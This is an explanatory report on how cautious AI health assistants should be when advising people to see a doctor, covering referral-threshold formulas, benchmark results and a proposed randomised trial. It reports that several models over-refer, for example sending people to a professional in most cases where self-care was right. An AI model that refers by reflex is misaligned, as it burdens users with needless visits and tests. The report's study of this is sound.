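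The Oxford transcripts show that people find it hard to sort through such a list. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers. The experiment did not measure anxiety, and it may not have caused much, since everyone was imagining an illness.

In the British survey, 18% of people who had used chatbots for health advice said this had been bad for their mental health, rising to 25% of those aged 18 to 24. Among all users, 53% said it had been good for their mental health. The question also covered emotional support, so the answers do not show how many people had become frightened of an illness. People who were already anxious may also be more likely to ask a chatbot and to feel worse afterwards, whatever it says.

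### What clinicians report

MDLinx collected comments that doctors, nurses and ambulance staff posted on Reddit in the summer of 2026. An emergency medical technician described patients who did not think they had an emergency until a chatbot scared them, and worried that a critical call might come in while the crew was busy with one of them. An emergency physician did not mind such visits, because judging what counts as an emergency is a doctor's job. But the physician was annoyed when patients kept arguing after a reassuring examination because AI had suggested something worse, such as a bleed in a child's brain.

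A nurse practitioner doubted that anything had changed and thought today's AI patients were probably "the same WebMD pts of 20 years ago", referring to a popular medical website. This is a fair challenge to the other accounts, since patients who say a chatbot sent them might once have said the same of a search engine or a relative.

These are anonymous anecdotes, and people with a complaint are more likely to post one. They show that chatbots sometimes prompt visits that clinicians consider needless, but not how often. Emergency staff also can't easily judge the overall effect, because they see the people a chatbot frightened into coming but not those it persuaded to stay at home, unless those people become seriously ill.

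## How much caution is right?

Making an assistant more cautious usually means it misses fewer serious illnesses but refers more people needlessly, so its developers have to decide, openly or not, how many needless referrals they would accept to catch one more serious illness. Doctors have had a formula for this kind of decision since 1975.

### The referral threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, published the formula in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis was uncertain. It gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good choices. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is similar to an assistant recommending that someone see a doctor.

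Let p be the chance that the person asking is seriously ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define the benefit, B, as the difference between how an ill patient fares with treatment and without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who is well. For an assistant, read "a visit" for "treatment". Referring someone then brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H, so the assistant should refer when

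p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (B + H) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. If a visit helps an ill person 99 times as much as it harms a well person, the threshold is 1%. At that risk, 99 well people are referred for every ill person, and the total harm to them equals the ill person's benefit.

B measures how much detecting the illness helps, not how bad the illness is. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease causes 95 units of harm, a detected one still causes 15, and an unneeded intervention causes 5. The benefit of detection is therefore 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. The possibility of a deadly illness adds a lot to the case for a visit if antibiotics would cure it today, but little if no doctor can treat it.

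Pauker and Kassirer (1980) later added a second threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is low, treat without testing when it is high, and test only in between. For an assistant, a clinic visit is the equivalent of the test. Someone at low risk should stay at home, someone with crushing chest pain should skip the clinic and call an ambulance, and the people in between should see a doctor. Asking the user another question is also a kind of test, and because it takes only a few seconds, it is worth doing over a much wider range of risks than a visit is.

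### Two invented assistants

Suppose that 10,000 people describe symptoms and 100 of them are seriously ill (these figures are invented). Assistant A is more cautious than Assistant B.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 60% | 85% |
| Ill people referred | 95 | 90 |
| Ill people missed | 5 | 10 |
| Well people referred | 3,960 | 1,485 |
| Total referred | 4,055 | 1,575 |

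Assistant A finds five more ill people but refers 2,475 more well people, or 495 for each extra case found. In the first section's example, the more cautious assistant made 36 extra needless referrals for each extra case found. The ratio is higher here mainly because far fewer of the people asking are ill.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a measure called net benefit, which puts both errors on one scale. Net benefit is the number of ill people found, minus the number of well people referred multiplied by the odds at the threshold. At a 1% threshold the odds are 1 to 99, so 99 needless referrals cancel out one case found. Assistant A scores 95 − 3,960/99 = 55, and Assistant B scores 90 − 1,485/99 = 75. Assistant B does as much good as an assistant that found 75 of the ill people and referred nobody else. Referring everyone scores 100 − 9,900/99 = 0, the same as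 referring nobody.

Assistant B does better overall even though it misses twice as many ill people. If Assistant A refers everyone that Assistant B does, it also refers 2,480 other people, five of whom are ill. Their risk is 0.2%, well below the 1% at which a visit is worth making.

The ranking changes with the ratio of benefit to harm:

| Benefit ÷ harm | Threshold | Refer nobody | Assistant B | Assistant A | Refer everyone |
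|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0 | −59 | −301 | −890 |
| 99 | 1% | 0 | 75 | 55 | 0 |
| 495 | 0.2% | 0 | 87 | 87 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0 | 89 | 93 | 95 |

The two assistants are equally good for someone who would accept 495 needless referrals to catch one extra case. Assistant A is the best choice for someone who would accept between 495 and about 1,190, and above that an assistant should refer everyone. People who want different amounts of caution could therefore agree on every figure about the assistants and still disagree about which one to use.

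### Finding the ratio

One way to find the ratio is to ask people what they would do. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He evidently considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes an imagined urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, a threshold of 10%. The urologist accepts that colleagues might go as low as 6%, but thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection.

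A developer could ask doctors and patients how many well people they would send to a clinic to find one who was seriously ill. The work described here includes no published answer for chatbots. The nearest thing to an official standard comes from trauma care. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested that 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage are acceptable. Those figures suit hospitals that can scan a patient quickly and downgrade the case. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for digital health companies, found too little evidence to recommend an acceptable error rate for symptom checkers, but they thought remote tools should lean towards caution.

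Another way to estimate the ratio is to add up the consequences, which at first favours caution. Suppose a visit cuts an ill person's chance of dying by one percentage point, and that survivors live another 40 years. The average gain is 1% of 40 years, or about 3,500 hours. If a needless visit takes three hours, the ratio is about 1,170, and Assistant A does better than Assistant B. With a gain of ten percentage points, the ratio is about 11,700 and everyone should go. Hardly anyone follows that rule, which would mean seeing a doctor about every symptom with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being serious. But the calculation shows why the three hours lost to a needless visit are a poor argument against caution.

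### Following the extra referrals

A needless visit can do much more harm than the loss of three hours. If all 2,475 of Assistant A's additional well people go to a doctor, a fifth of them have a scan, and 15% of the scans show an incidental finding, then 495 people are scanned and about 74 have a finding to follow up, or about 15 for each extra ill person found. The 15% is also invented, and is low for a chest CT.

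Each needless referral therefore carries a 3% chance of an incidental finding. If following one up takes 60 hours on average, including appointments, further scans and time lost to worry, H rises by 1.8 hours to 4.8 hours. The ratio falls from 1,170 to about 730, which still favours Assistant A.

Deaths change the result more than hours do. Rarely, a biopsy or an operation on a harmless lump kills someone who would have lived another 40 years. If that happened to about 1 in 4,600 people with an incidental finding, H would rise to about seven hours and the ratio would fall to 495, where the two assistants tie. Any higher death rate would favour Assistant B. The choice between the assistants could therefore depend on a death rate that nobody has measured among people whom a chatbot sent to a doctor. Such deaths would be too rare for any clinic to notice, and the studies of care cascades described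 earlier were not designed to detect harms this rare.

H also differs between complaints, because some lead to scans much more often than others. B differs too, and both are higher for vague chest pain than for a sore throat. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a threshold also depends on how ill the patient is, so it can change from day to day. Giving an assistant the same level of caution for every symptom would be wrong for most of them.

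### Does the formula build in overuse?

Some specialists in medical decisions think the formula itself encourages too much medical care. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) uses the example of tuberculosis, for which one estimate put the benefit of drug treatment at 36 times the harm. Under the formula, doctors should then treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 1/37, or 2.7%. Among patients at that threshold, 36 of every 37 people treated do not have tuberculosis. Djulbegovic and colleagues doubt that this is a rational way to run a health service. Regulators approve drugs only if the benefits outweigh the harms, and doctors regard most tests as harmless, so a doctor who follows the formula will test and treat a great many people.

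If H included every harm, the 36 would not be cases of overuse, because their treatment was worth the risk when it was given, even though it turned out not to help them. By the same reasoning, many of the referrals counted as needless in the example above were sensible when the assistant made them. The objection is strongest when people leave harms out of H. A doctor who thinks a scan is harmless sets H close to zero, which also brings the threshold close to zero, and the formula then appears to justify scanning everyone.

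Djulbegovic and his co-authors also discuss regret, which raised the threshold in the tuberculosis example from 2.7% to between 20% and 60%. They note that regret can instead lower the threshold if a decision-maker would feel worse about missing an illness than about causing needless harm. A developer facing a lawsuit over a missed clot is probably in that position.

### What a simple threshold misses

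The 1975 model was deliberately simple. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the model's assumptions, including a single possible illness with a well-defined, effective treatment. It adds that people accept this kind of analysis more readily for populations than for individuals.

A symptom usually has several possible causes, and considering each one separately leads to too little caution. Suppose a headache has four possible serious causes, each with a 0.3% chance, and the threshold for seeing a doctor is 1%. No single cause justifies a visit. But one visit can check for all four, and together they have a 1.2% chance, so the person should go.

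Another complication could raise the threshold instead. Advice does good or harm only if it changes what someone does, and very ill people may go to a doctor whatever the assistant tells them. The NHS 111 callers who were ill enough to go against the line's advice may be an example. If a referral changes the behaviour of 40% of the ill people who receive it but 70% of the well ones, a ratio of 99 falls to about 57 and the threshold rises from 1% to 1.7%.

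Patients also differ in what they want. Djulbegovic, Hozo and their co-authors add a weight to the formula for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Doubling the weight doubles the threshold. A man who dreads hospitals might reasonably stay at home at a risk at which someone else would see a doctor the same day. An assistant could ask about these preferences, or give its estimate of the risk and let the user decide, though people find small probabilities hard to judge.

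Cost and distance are harder to deal with. If a visit costs someone three times as much because they have no insurance and live far from a clinic, the formula raises their threshold from 1% to about 3%. An assistant that followed it would send a rich person to a doctor but advise a poor person with the same symptoms to stay at home, although the illness is just as dangerous to both. Some users would want that advice, but others would be appalled to learn they had received it. It would be better to reduce the cost by suggesting a phone line, a pharmacist or a free clinic. Accuracy also matters more for these users. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* warns that where care is limited or costly, people may use a confident answer as a shortcut even when it is wrong.

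### Should other patients count?

So far H has included only harm to the person asking, but a needless appointment may also delay someone else. It delays nobody if the clinic has free slots, but suppose the clinic is full and the appointment pushes one waiting patient back by a week. If 5% of waiting patients are seriously ill, and the delay reduces the benefit of their visit by a tenth, the expected harm to strangers is 0.5% of that benefit.

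For a user who lives next door to a free clinic and has time to spare, the burden of a needless visit might be only 0.1% of the benefit. If the assistant considers only her interests, her threshold is about 0.1%, and Assistant A's advice is better. If it also counts the waiting patients, the threshold rises to about 0.6%, and Assistant B's advice is better. Counting them makes much less difference for someone who finds a visit more burdensome, because her threshold is already high. The ethical question of whether to count other patients therefore matters most for people who can see a doctor cheaply and easily, in places where the clinics are full.

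One answer is that an assistant should consider only its user. People tell it their symptoms expecting advice for their own good, as they would from their own doctor. If they learned that it was also trying to save appointments for others, they might exaggerate their symptoms or stop believing its reassurance, which is its main tool for reducing needless care. It also doesn't know who else is waiting, so an appointment it saves might go to another healthy person. And rationing is a job for health services that answer to the public, whereas a private company would be doing it in secret.

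The other answer is that an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people is making something like public policy, even if its developers don't see it that way. Triage nurses weigh one patient's needs against another's, and most people think they should. The users and the patients waiting for care are also largely the same people at different times. Someone choosing a rule without knowing whether they would be the worried person asking or the sick person waiting would want it to consider both.

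Medical ethics does not settle how much caution is right. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale describe the question as a conflict between a doctor's duty to the individual and a utilitarian concern for society, and think some such conflicts may have no coherent solution. Many doctors reason from four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice, which includes balancing individual and public goods. These principles are deliberately unranked, as Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*.

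Models nevertheless tend to favor particular answers. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. The physicians' choices gave more weight to autonomy than to justice or nonmaleficence, and most of the models fell within the physicians' range. But in 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, while 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. Millions of people using one assistant will mostly get the same view, even on questions where several doctors might give them different ones.

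In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), by contrast, all 11 models tested preferred justice to the other values, usually in the form of equal shares for everyone. They gave priority to need less often, which would be a poor approach to triage, where the sickest should come first. Neither study examined whether a user with a mild symptom should stay at home for the sake of others, so the results show only that models don't necessarily put the patient in front of them first.

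An assistant's advice can also depend on who set it up. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, discuss a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. They told GPT-4 to consider growth hormone treatment for him as his doctor, as an insurance company and as his parents, and they warn that the competing parties' values are fundamentally incompatible. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a talk by co-author Isaac Kohane about a case in which the AI's judgement changed with the perspective while the facts stayed the same. An assistant run by an insurer could count the insurer's bills as part of H, and its users would see only slightly more reassuring advice.

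A reasonable compromise is for an assistant to decide *whether* someone needs care based only on that person's interests, and to consider other patients when choosing *where* to send them. For example, it could recommend a pharmacist instead of an emergency department when the pharmacist would serve the user just as well. A health service that wants its queues to affect whether people are sent for care at all could set and publish the threshold itself. Under this compromise, the assistant would still send the user next door to the free clinic to a doctor for a 1 in 500 risk. The clinic would have to manage its own queue by asking people about their symptoms when they book and seeing the sickest first.

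## How to test whether referral advice is well calibrated

After choosing a referral threshold, a developer still has to check whether the assistant follows it. Researchers call both risk estimates and advice "calibrated", but the word means something different in each case.

### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated advice

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often things happen. If an assistant gives each of 1,000 people a 2% chance of serious illness, about 20 of them should turn out to be seriously ill. Advice is calibrated when the assistant refers the people whose risk is above the referral threshold and reassures the rest. If the threshold is 1% and the assistant tells all 1,000 to stay at home, its advice is wrong even though its probabilities are calibrated.

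*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can assign probabilities well but still do badly at choosing the right advice. The study gave five models 135 stages from CARE-BENCH, the triage test by Hua and colleagues, and collected the probability each model put on each of the four kinds of advice. Jev, which the company TypeSafe built to output probabilities, had the lowest (best) Brier score, a measure of the squared gap between the probabilities and the right answers. But it came fourth of the five at choosing the right advice.

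The researchers also tried a forecast that ignored the patient and gave every case the same four probabilities, based on how common each answer was in another part of the data. Its confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, while the five models were off by 13 to 32 points. On this measure alone, a triage tool that recommends a non-urgent appointment to everybody would rank above all five models.

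*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to examine both kinds of calibration together. The researchers ask a model how likely each patient is to need emergency care, then compare those estimates with its recommendations to work out how much more weight it gives a missed emergency than a needless referral. For example, a model that refers people whenever its own estimate exceeds 5% acts as if a missed emergency were 19 times as bad as a needless referral.

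This is useful because the two faults need different fixes. If the model's estimates are wrong, it needs better medical judgement or more information about the patient. If the estimates are right but the referral threshold is wrong, the developer can change the threshold.

The method works only if a model's stated estimates are informative, and sometimes they aren't. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on interactive triage cases built from health records, using five levels of urgency. Some models were no less confident when they placed a patient from the two most urgent levels in the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they made such errors.

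### Which figures to report

Many triage tests report a model's accuracy or its F1 score, which combines the share of referrals that were correct with the share of needed referrals that the model made. Both measures give unnecessary referrals and missed referrals the same weight. If 100 people need care, an assistant that refers 90 of them along with 50 people who don't need it has an F1 score of 0.75. An assistant that refers 60 of them and nobody else has the same score, though it misses 40 people who need care and the first misses 10.

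Real models show the same problem. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, collected 914 cases from five public sources and used the same four levels of care as the ChatGPT Health test. They ran 12 models in two formats. In one the model picked a level, and in the other it answered in ordinary prose and GPT-4.1 judged which level the answer conveyed. These are the results for three of the models on the 527 cases with a single right answer:

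| Model | Format | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Picks a level | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Prose | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Picks a level | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prose | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Picks a level | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

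GPT-5.4 was 77.2% accurate in both formats, but most of its errors overstated urgency in one and understated it in the other. Accuracy alone would not show this difference.

A good report gives over-triage and under-triage separately for each level of urgency. When the 12 models picked a level, their error rates ranged from 13% to 84% on cases that needed only home monitoring, and from under 1% to 34% on emergencies. The size of the errors also matters, because telling someone with a stroke to see a doctor tomorrow is less dangerous than telling them to rest. In *ELICITED*, the ranking of models changed with how large an error had to be to count.

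To compare two assistants, a report should also give the number of needless referrals the more cautious one makes for each extra serious case it finds, and the net benefit of both over a range of thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for referring everyone and referring no one. An assistant that does worse than either line at some threshold is no use to a person with that threshold. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a 0.01 higher net benefit is equivalent to correctly identifying one more ill person per 100.

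Net benefit also combines correct and needless referrals into a single number. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) points out that two models can have the same net benefit with different numbers of each. The two invented assistants in the previous section had the same net benefit at a threshold of 0.2%, although one sent 2,475 more well people to a doctor. That difference would matter to a health service with full clinics, so the raw counts belong in the report as well.

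### How the choice of cases and format distorts results

Many tests contain a far higher proportion of serious cases than real queries do. In the *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test by the clinical software company Cortico, 640 of the 900 synthetic patients are seriously ill. An assistant with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% would refer 712 of them, and about 15% of those referrals would be needless. If 1% of the people asking were seriously ill, about 98% of the same assistant's referrals would be needless.

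Collecting real queries in their natural proportions would avoid this, but the test would include very few emergencies. It is better to include plenty of cases at every level of urgency, measure the error rate at each level, and weight those rates by how common each level is among real users. This still assumes that the minor cases in the test resemble real minor complaints, so it fails if the researchers picked unusually tricky ones.

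Tests on written cases also leave out the user. People in the Oxford experiment did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that these tools should be judged on how they perform in real-world triage.

Allowing a model to ask questions makes a test more realistic but harder to score. In CARE-BENCH, the patient's next message is the same whatever the model asks, so a model gets no benefit from a good question. A simulated patient who reveals a fact only when asked would reward good questions, but someone must still decide which questions were worth asking.

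A study by You and colleagues found that whether models ask for more information depends heavily on how researchers pose the choice. When Jev chose among four kinds of advice, it asked for more information at only 3 of the 37 stages where it should have. When the researchers asked it separately whether it had enough information, it correctly said no at 36 of the 37, but it also said no at 54 of the 98 stages where it already had enough. A test that counted only missed questions would rate the second method as nearly perfect, even though the unnecessary questions would frustrate users.

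Small changes in wording also matter. Rephrasing that separate question changed Jev's decision at 15 to 17 of the 135 stages, depending on the type of output, while repeating the same request changed it at one or two. A test should therefore present each case in several wordings, run each wording several times, and report how often the advice changes.

The right advice also depends on where the patient lives. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their four kinds of advice leave out local differences, such as whether someone can get a same-day appointment or call a nurse. "See a doctor within 48 hours" is good advice in a city midweek but hard to follow in a village over a holiday weekend. If a test case doesn't mention what care is available, a model's recommendation to go to an emergency department might reflect over-caution or an assumption that nothing else is open.

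### Who decides the right answer

Most tests use doctors' opinions as the standard. Linzmayer and colleagues recruited 20 emergency physicians, had five of them rate each case, and found that they were too divided on 217 of 667 cases to give a reliable answer. For 20 of the most disputed cases, a further physician review matched the panel's middle answer only six times. Emergency physicians may also set a low threshold for urgent care, because they mostly see people who have already decided to come to hospital. A panel of GPs might set a higher one, which would make the same model look more cautious.

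Researchers could instead judge the advice by what happened to the patient later, which avoids relying on doctors' habits but introduces other errors. A person with a 5% chance of a clot in the lung should see a doctor, but 19 out of 20 such people will turn out not to have one. Counting those 19 referrals as errors would penalise good advice. A test based on later diagnoses would also count overdiagnosis as a success. If a scan finds a harmless thyroid cancer, the assistant will appear to have correctly sent a cancer patient to a doctor. Outcomes such as emergency admission or death are safer to use, but too rare for a test with a few hundred cases.

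Many tests also use one model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. This seems to work fairly well for judging urgency. In a sample of 132 answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with two human graders 75% and 84% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 73% of the time. But the human graders were researchers applying the same written rules as the model. A frightened person might interpret the answer differently, so it would be worth asking members of the public what they would do after reading it.

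A grader or a test can also have the same faults as the models it evaluates. Cortico reports that three of the four highest-scoring models on its test were also used to build the test.

### How HealthBench scores referrals

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known test of health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists seven themes, including emergency referrals (482 conversations) and seeking context (594).

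HealthBench treats needless *emergency* referral as an error. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), whose company makes a clinical assistant, explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that the emergency theme covers both failing to escalate and escalating unnecessarily. A study by You and colleagues used 453 HealthBench conversations, of which physicians had classed 139 as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies and 180 as depending on something the user had not said. The study asked models to choose among these three categories. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly chose the emergency category for 3 of the 134 non-emergencies, but for 30 of the 180 conditional cases.

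HealthBench is much less suitable for detecting needless ordinary appointments. Linzmayer and colleagues sorted its emergency conversations into four levels of care. Monitoring at home was clearly right in only 10 of the 308 cases with an agreed answer. Three-quarters of the cases with a single right answer were emergencies.

Some of the scoring criteria also reward recommending a professional. In one example, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. An answer earns 5 points for expressing suitable uncertainty and another 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. In another, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is bleeding badly. An answer that doesn't say to call for emergency help misses 10 points and loses another 10. These criteria are reasonable for their own cases, but none of the worked examples from Ravichandran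 and colleagues or Inspect Evals deducts points for suggesting an ordinary appointment that the user does not need. Other criteria may do so, but a developer seeking a higher score would have little reason to remove "see your doctor" from the end of an answer.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, also criticises the criteria because people wrote and weighted them without explaining why one matters more than another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. They disagreed most often about seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), the two themes that matter most here.

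Missing information seems to cause some of this disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked details that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. The second rate was about the same as in cases with no uncertainty. Adding the missing details would make the standard more reliable, but it would prevent testing whether the model asks for them.

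These criteria can also be used to train models. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on a subset of HealthBench, rewarding it for meeting criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as emergency referral. If the criteria favour referral, this kind of training could make the model favour it too.

OpenAI's newer test, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as consulting on a patient's care, writing notes and researching medical questions, so it does not fill the gap. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the test's criteria with official guidelines. Guidelines supported about 89% of the clinical criteria and contradicted 28 criteria. The criteria are therefore mostly sound, but they are of little use for judging whether a person with a sore throat should stay at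 home.

A more recent test from another group, *PatientAgentBench* (2026), does cover conversations with patients. It sensibly does not penalise a model for skipping questions in a clear emergency. But its definition of "dangerous triage" includes only failures to recommend enough care.

### Attempts to improve calibration

One approach is to make the assistant follow rules that doctors have written. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built TriageMD, a chatbot based on 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family medical guide. One part of the system picks a flowchart based on the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another interprets each reply as a yes or no, and a third writes the messages. Each flowchart ends in a recommendation such as self-care, an appointment or emergency care.

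The system picked the right flowchart 84.7% of the time, and a text search put the right one in its top three matches 95.3% of the time. The system handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, which included holding back when a reply was unclear. If a flowchart took five questions and the errors were independent, the system would pick the right flowchart and complete it without a mistake about 81% of the time. Most of the failures would come from choosing the wrong flowchart. That often happened when a patient mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, where a mistake could be dangerous.

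Language models wrote all the patients' messages, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the final advice was too urgent or not urgent enough. The approach is still promising, since GPT-5.2's over-triage nearly disappeared in the earlier test when it had the nurses' guideline. Flowcharts also make the threshold visible, so doctors can debate it and change it. But an assistant that faithfully follows a cautious chart will still give cautious advice.

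Another approach is to change how the model reasons. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (April 2026), Kopka and Feufel tested two prompts based on research into how people make decisions in practice. One told the model to decide whether the situation was familiar, pick an action and imagine carrying it out. The other told it to form an initial explanation and revise it as it considered more of the facts. They ran ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, ten times on each of 45 descriptions written by real patients.

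| Prompt | Correct overall | Correct when self-care was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 63.3% | 13.4% |
| Recognise a familiar situation | 67.6% | 29.8% |
| Form and revise an explanation | 66.7% | 24.6% |

The better prompt more than doubled correct self-care advice, but the models still sent people to a professional in about seven in ten cases that didn't need one. Members of the public did better in the earlier study, getting 47% of such cases right, although the cases were different. Kopka and Feufel report that accuracy on emergencies stayed high, but only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the test could easily fail to detect a prompt that made models miss one emergency in 20.

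Developers can also adjust the threshold after training. A study by You and colleagues used one set of cases to choose a threshold at which Jev would make unnecessary requests for information no more than 10% of the time. On new cases the rate was about 15%, and Jev recognised 26 of the 37 stages where it needed to ask. That is much better than 3, but a threshold that works on one group of patients may not work as well on another.

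### A trial that could settle the dispute

Whether cautious advice harms people depends on what they and their doctors do next, so tests of written answers cannot show it. The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a more or less cautious assistant and, with their consent, link their chats to their medical records. Both assistants would use the same model and differ only in their referral threshold. A third group could have an assistant that gives health information without referral advice, which would show whether such advice increases or reduces the amount of care people receive overall.

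The researchers would count visits, tests, new diagnoses, treatments, missed emergencies and deaths for at least a year. A missed emergency could mean a hospital admission for something like a stroke or heart attack within a week of the assistant advising the person to wait. The researchers would compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the advice, because an assistant's real effect depends partly on whether people follow its advice. To measure whether other patients wait longer, they would have to assign whole areas, rather than individuals, to each assistant.

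A large trial of medical AI has already been run in ordinary clinics. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes the trial, which covered 39,849 visits in Nairobi and found that clinicians with an AI safety net made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. It measured clinicians' errors, but the proposed trial would need to measure what happens to patients.

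The trial could also reveal overdiagnosis, by the method described in the first section of checking whether the group with fewer diagnoses ever catches up. For this, the researchers could give both groups the same assistant after two years and keep following their records. These invented figures show what they might find for cancer, per 100,000 people:

| | Less cautious assistant | More cautious, if it finds cancers earlier | More cautious, if it causes overdiagnosis |
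|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed by year 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Diagnosed by year 10 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Advanced when found, by year 10 | 1,500 | 1,450 | 1,500 |

The number of advanced cancers gives a second check, because it falls only if the cautious assistant finds dangerous cancers earlier. The result could be a mixture of the two patterns. One year of follow-up would be enough to count extra visits and tests but far too short to tell the patterns apart.

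Sample size is the main difficulty. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The rates below are invented but show how quickly the numbers grow:

| Outcome within a year | Less cautious | More cautious | People needed in each group |
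|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a doctor | 60% | 62% | 9,300 |
| New diagnosis of one common condition | 1.0% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| Missed emergency | 0.12% | 0.10% | 431,000 |
| Died | 0.50% | 0.49% | 7.7 million |
| Diagnosed with thyroid cancer | 0.0100% | 0.0105% | 64 million |

A trial with a few hundred thousand people could therefore show whether cautious advice leads to more visits and more diagnoses of common conditions, but not whether it saves one life in 10,000 or slightly raises diagnoses of a rare cancer. Combining several cancers that doctors often overdiagnose would make small effects easier to detect, as would counting emergency admissions as well as deaths.

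These numbers are also too low for a simple trial, because they are only enough if the two assistants would give every participant different advice. If the advice differed for only one person in five, the difference between the groups would shrink to a fifth and the trial would need about 25 times as many people. A more efficient design would run both assistants in the background whenever someone described a symptom, and randomise only the people for whom the assistants' advice differed.

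This design concentrates the trial on cases where staying at home might be dangerous, so an ethics committee would need good reason to think that neither piece of advice was clearly better. The committee could limit the trial to the kinds of case on which doctors disagree. The 217 cases on which the emergency physicians disagreed suggest there would be plenty. An independent board could check the missed emergencies every few weeks and stop the trial if one group had too many.
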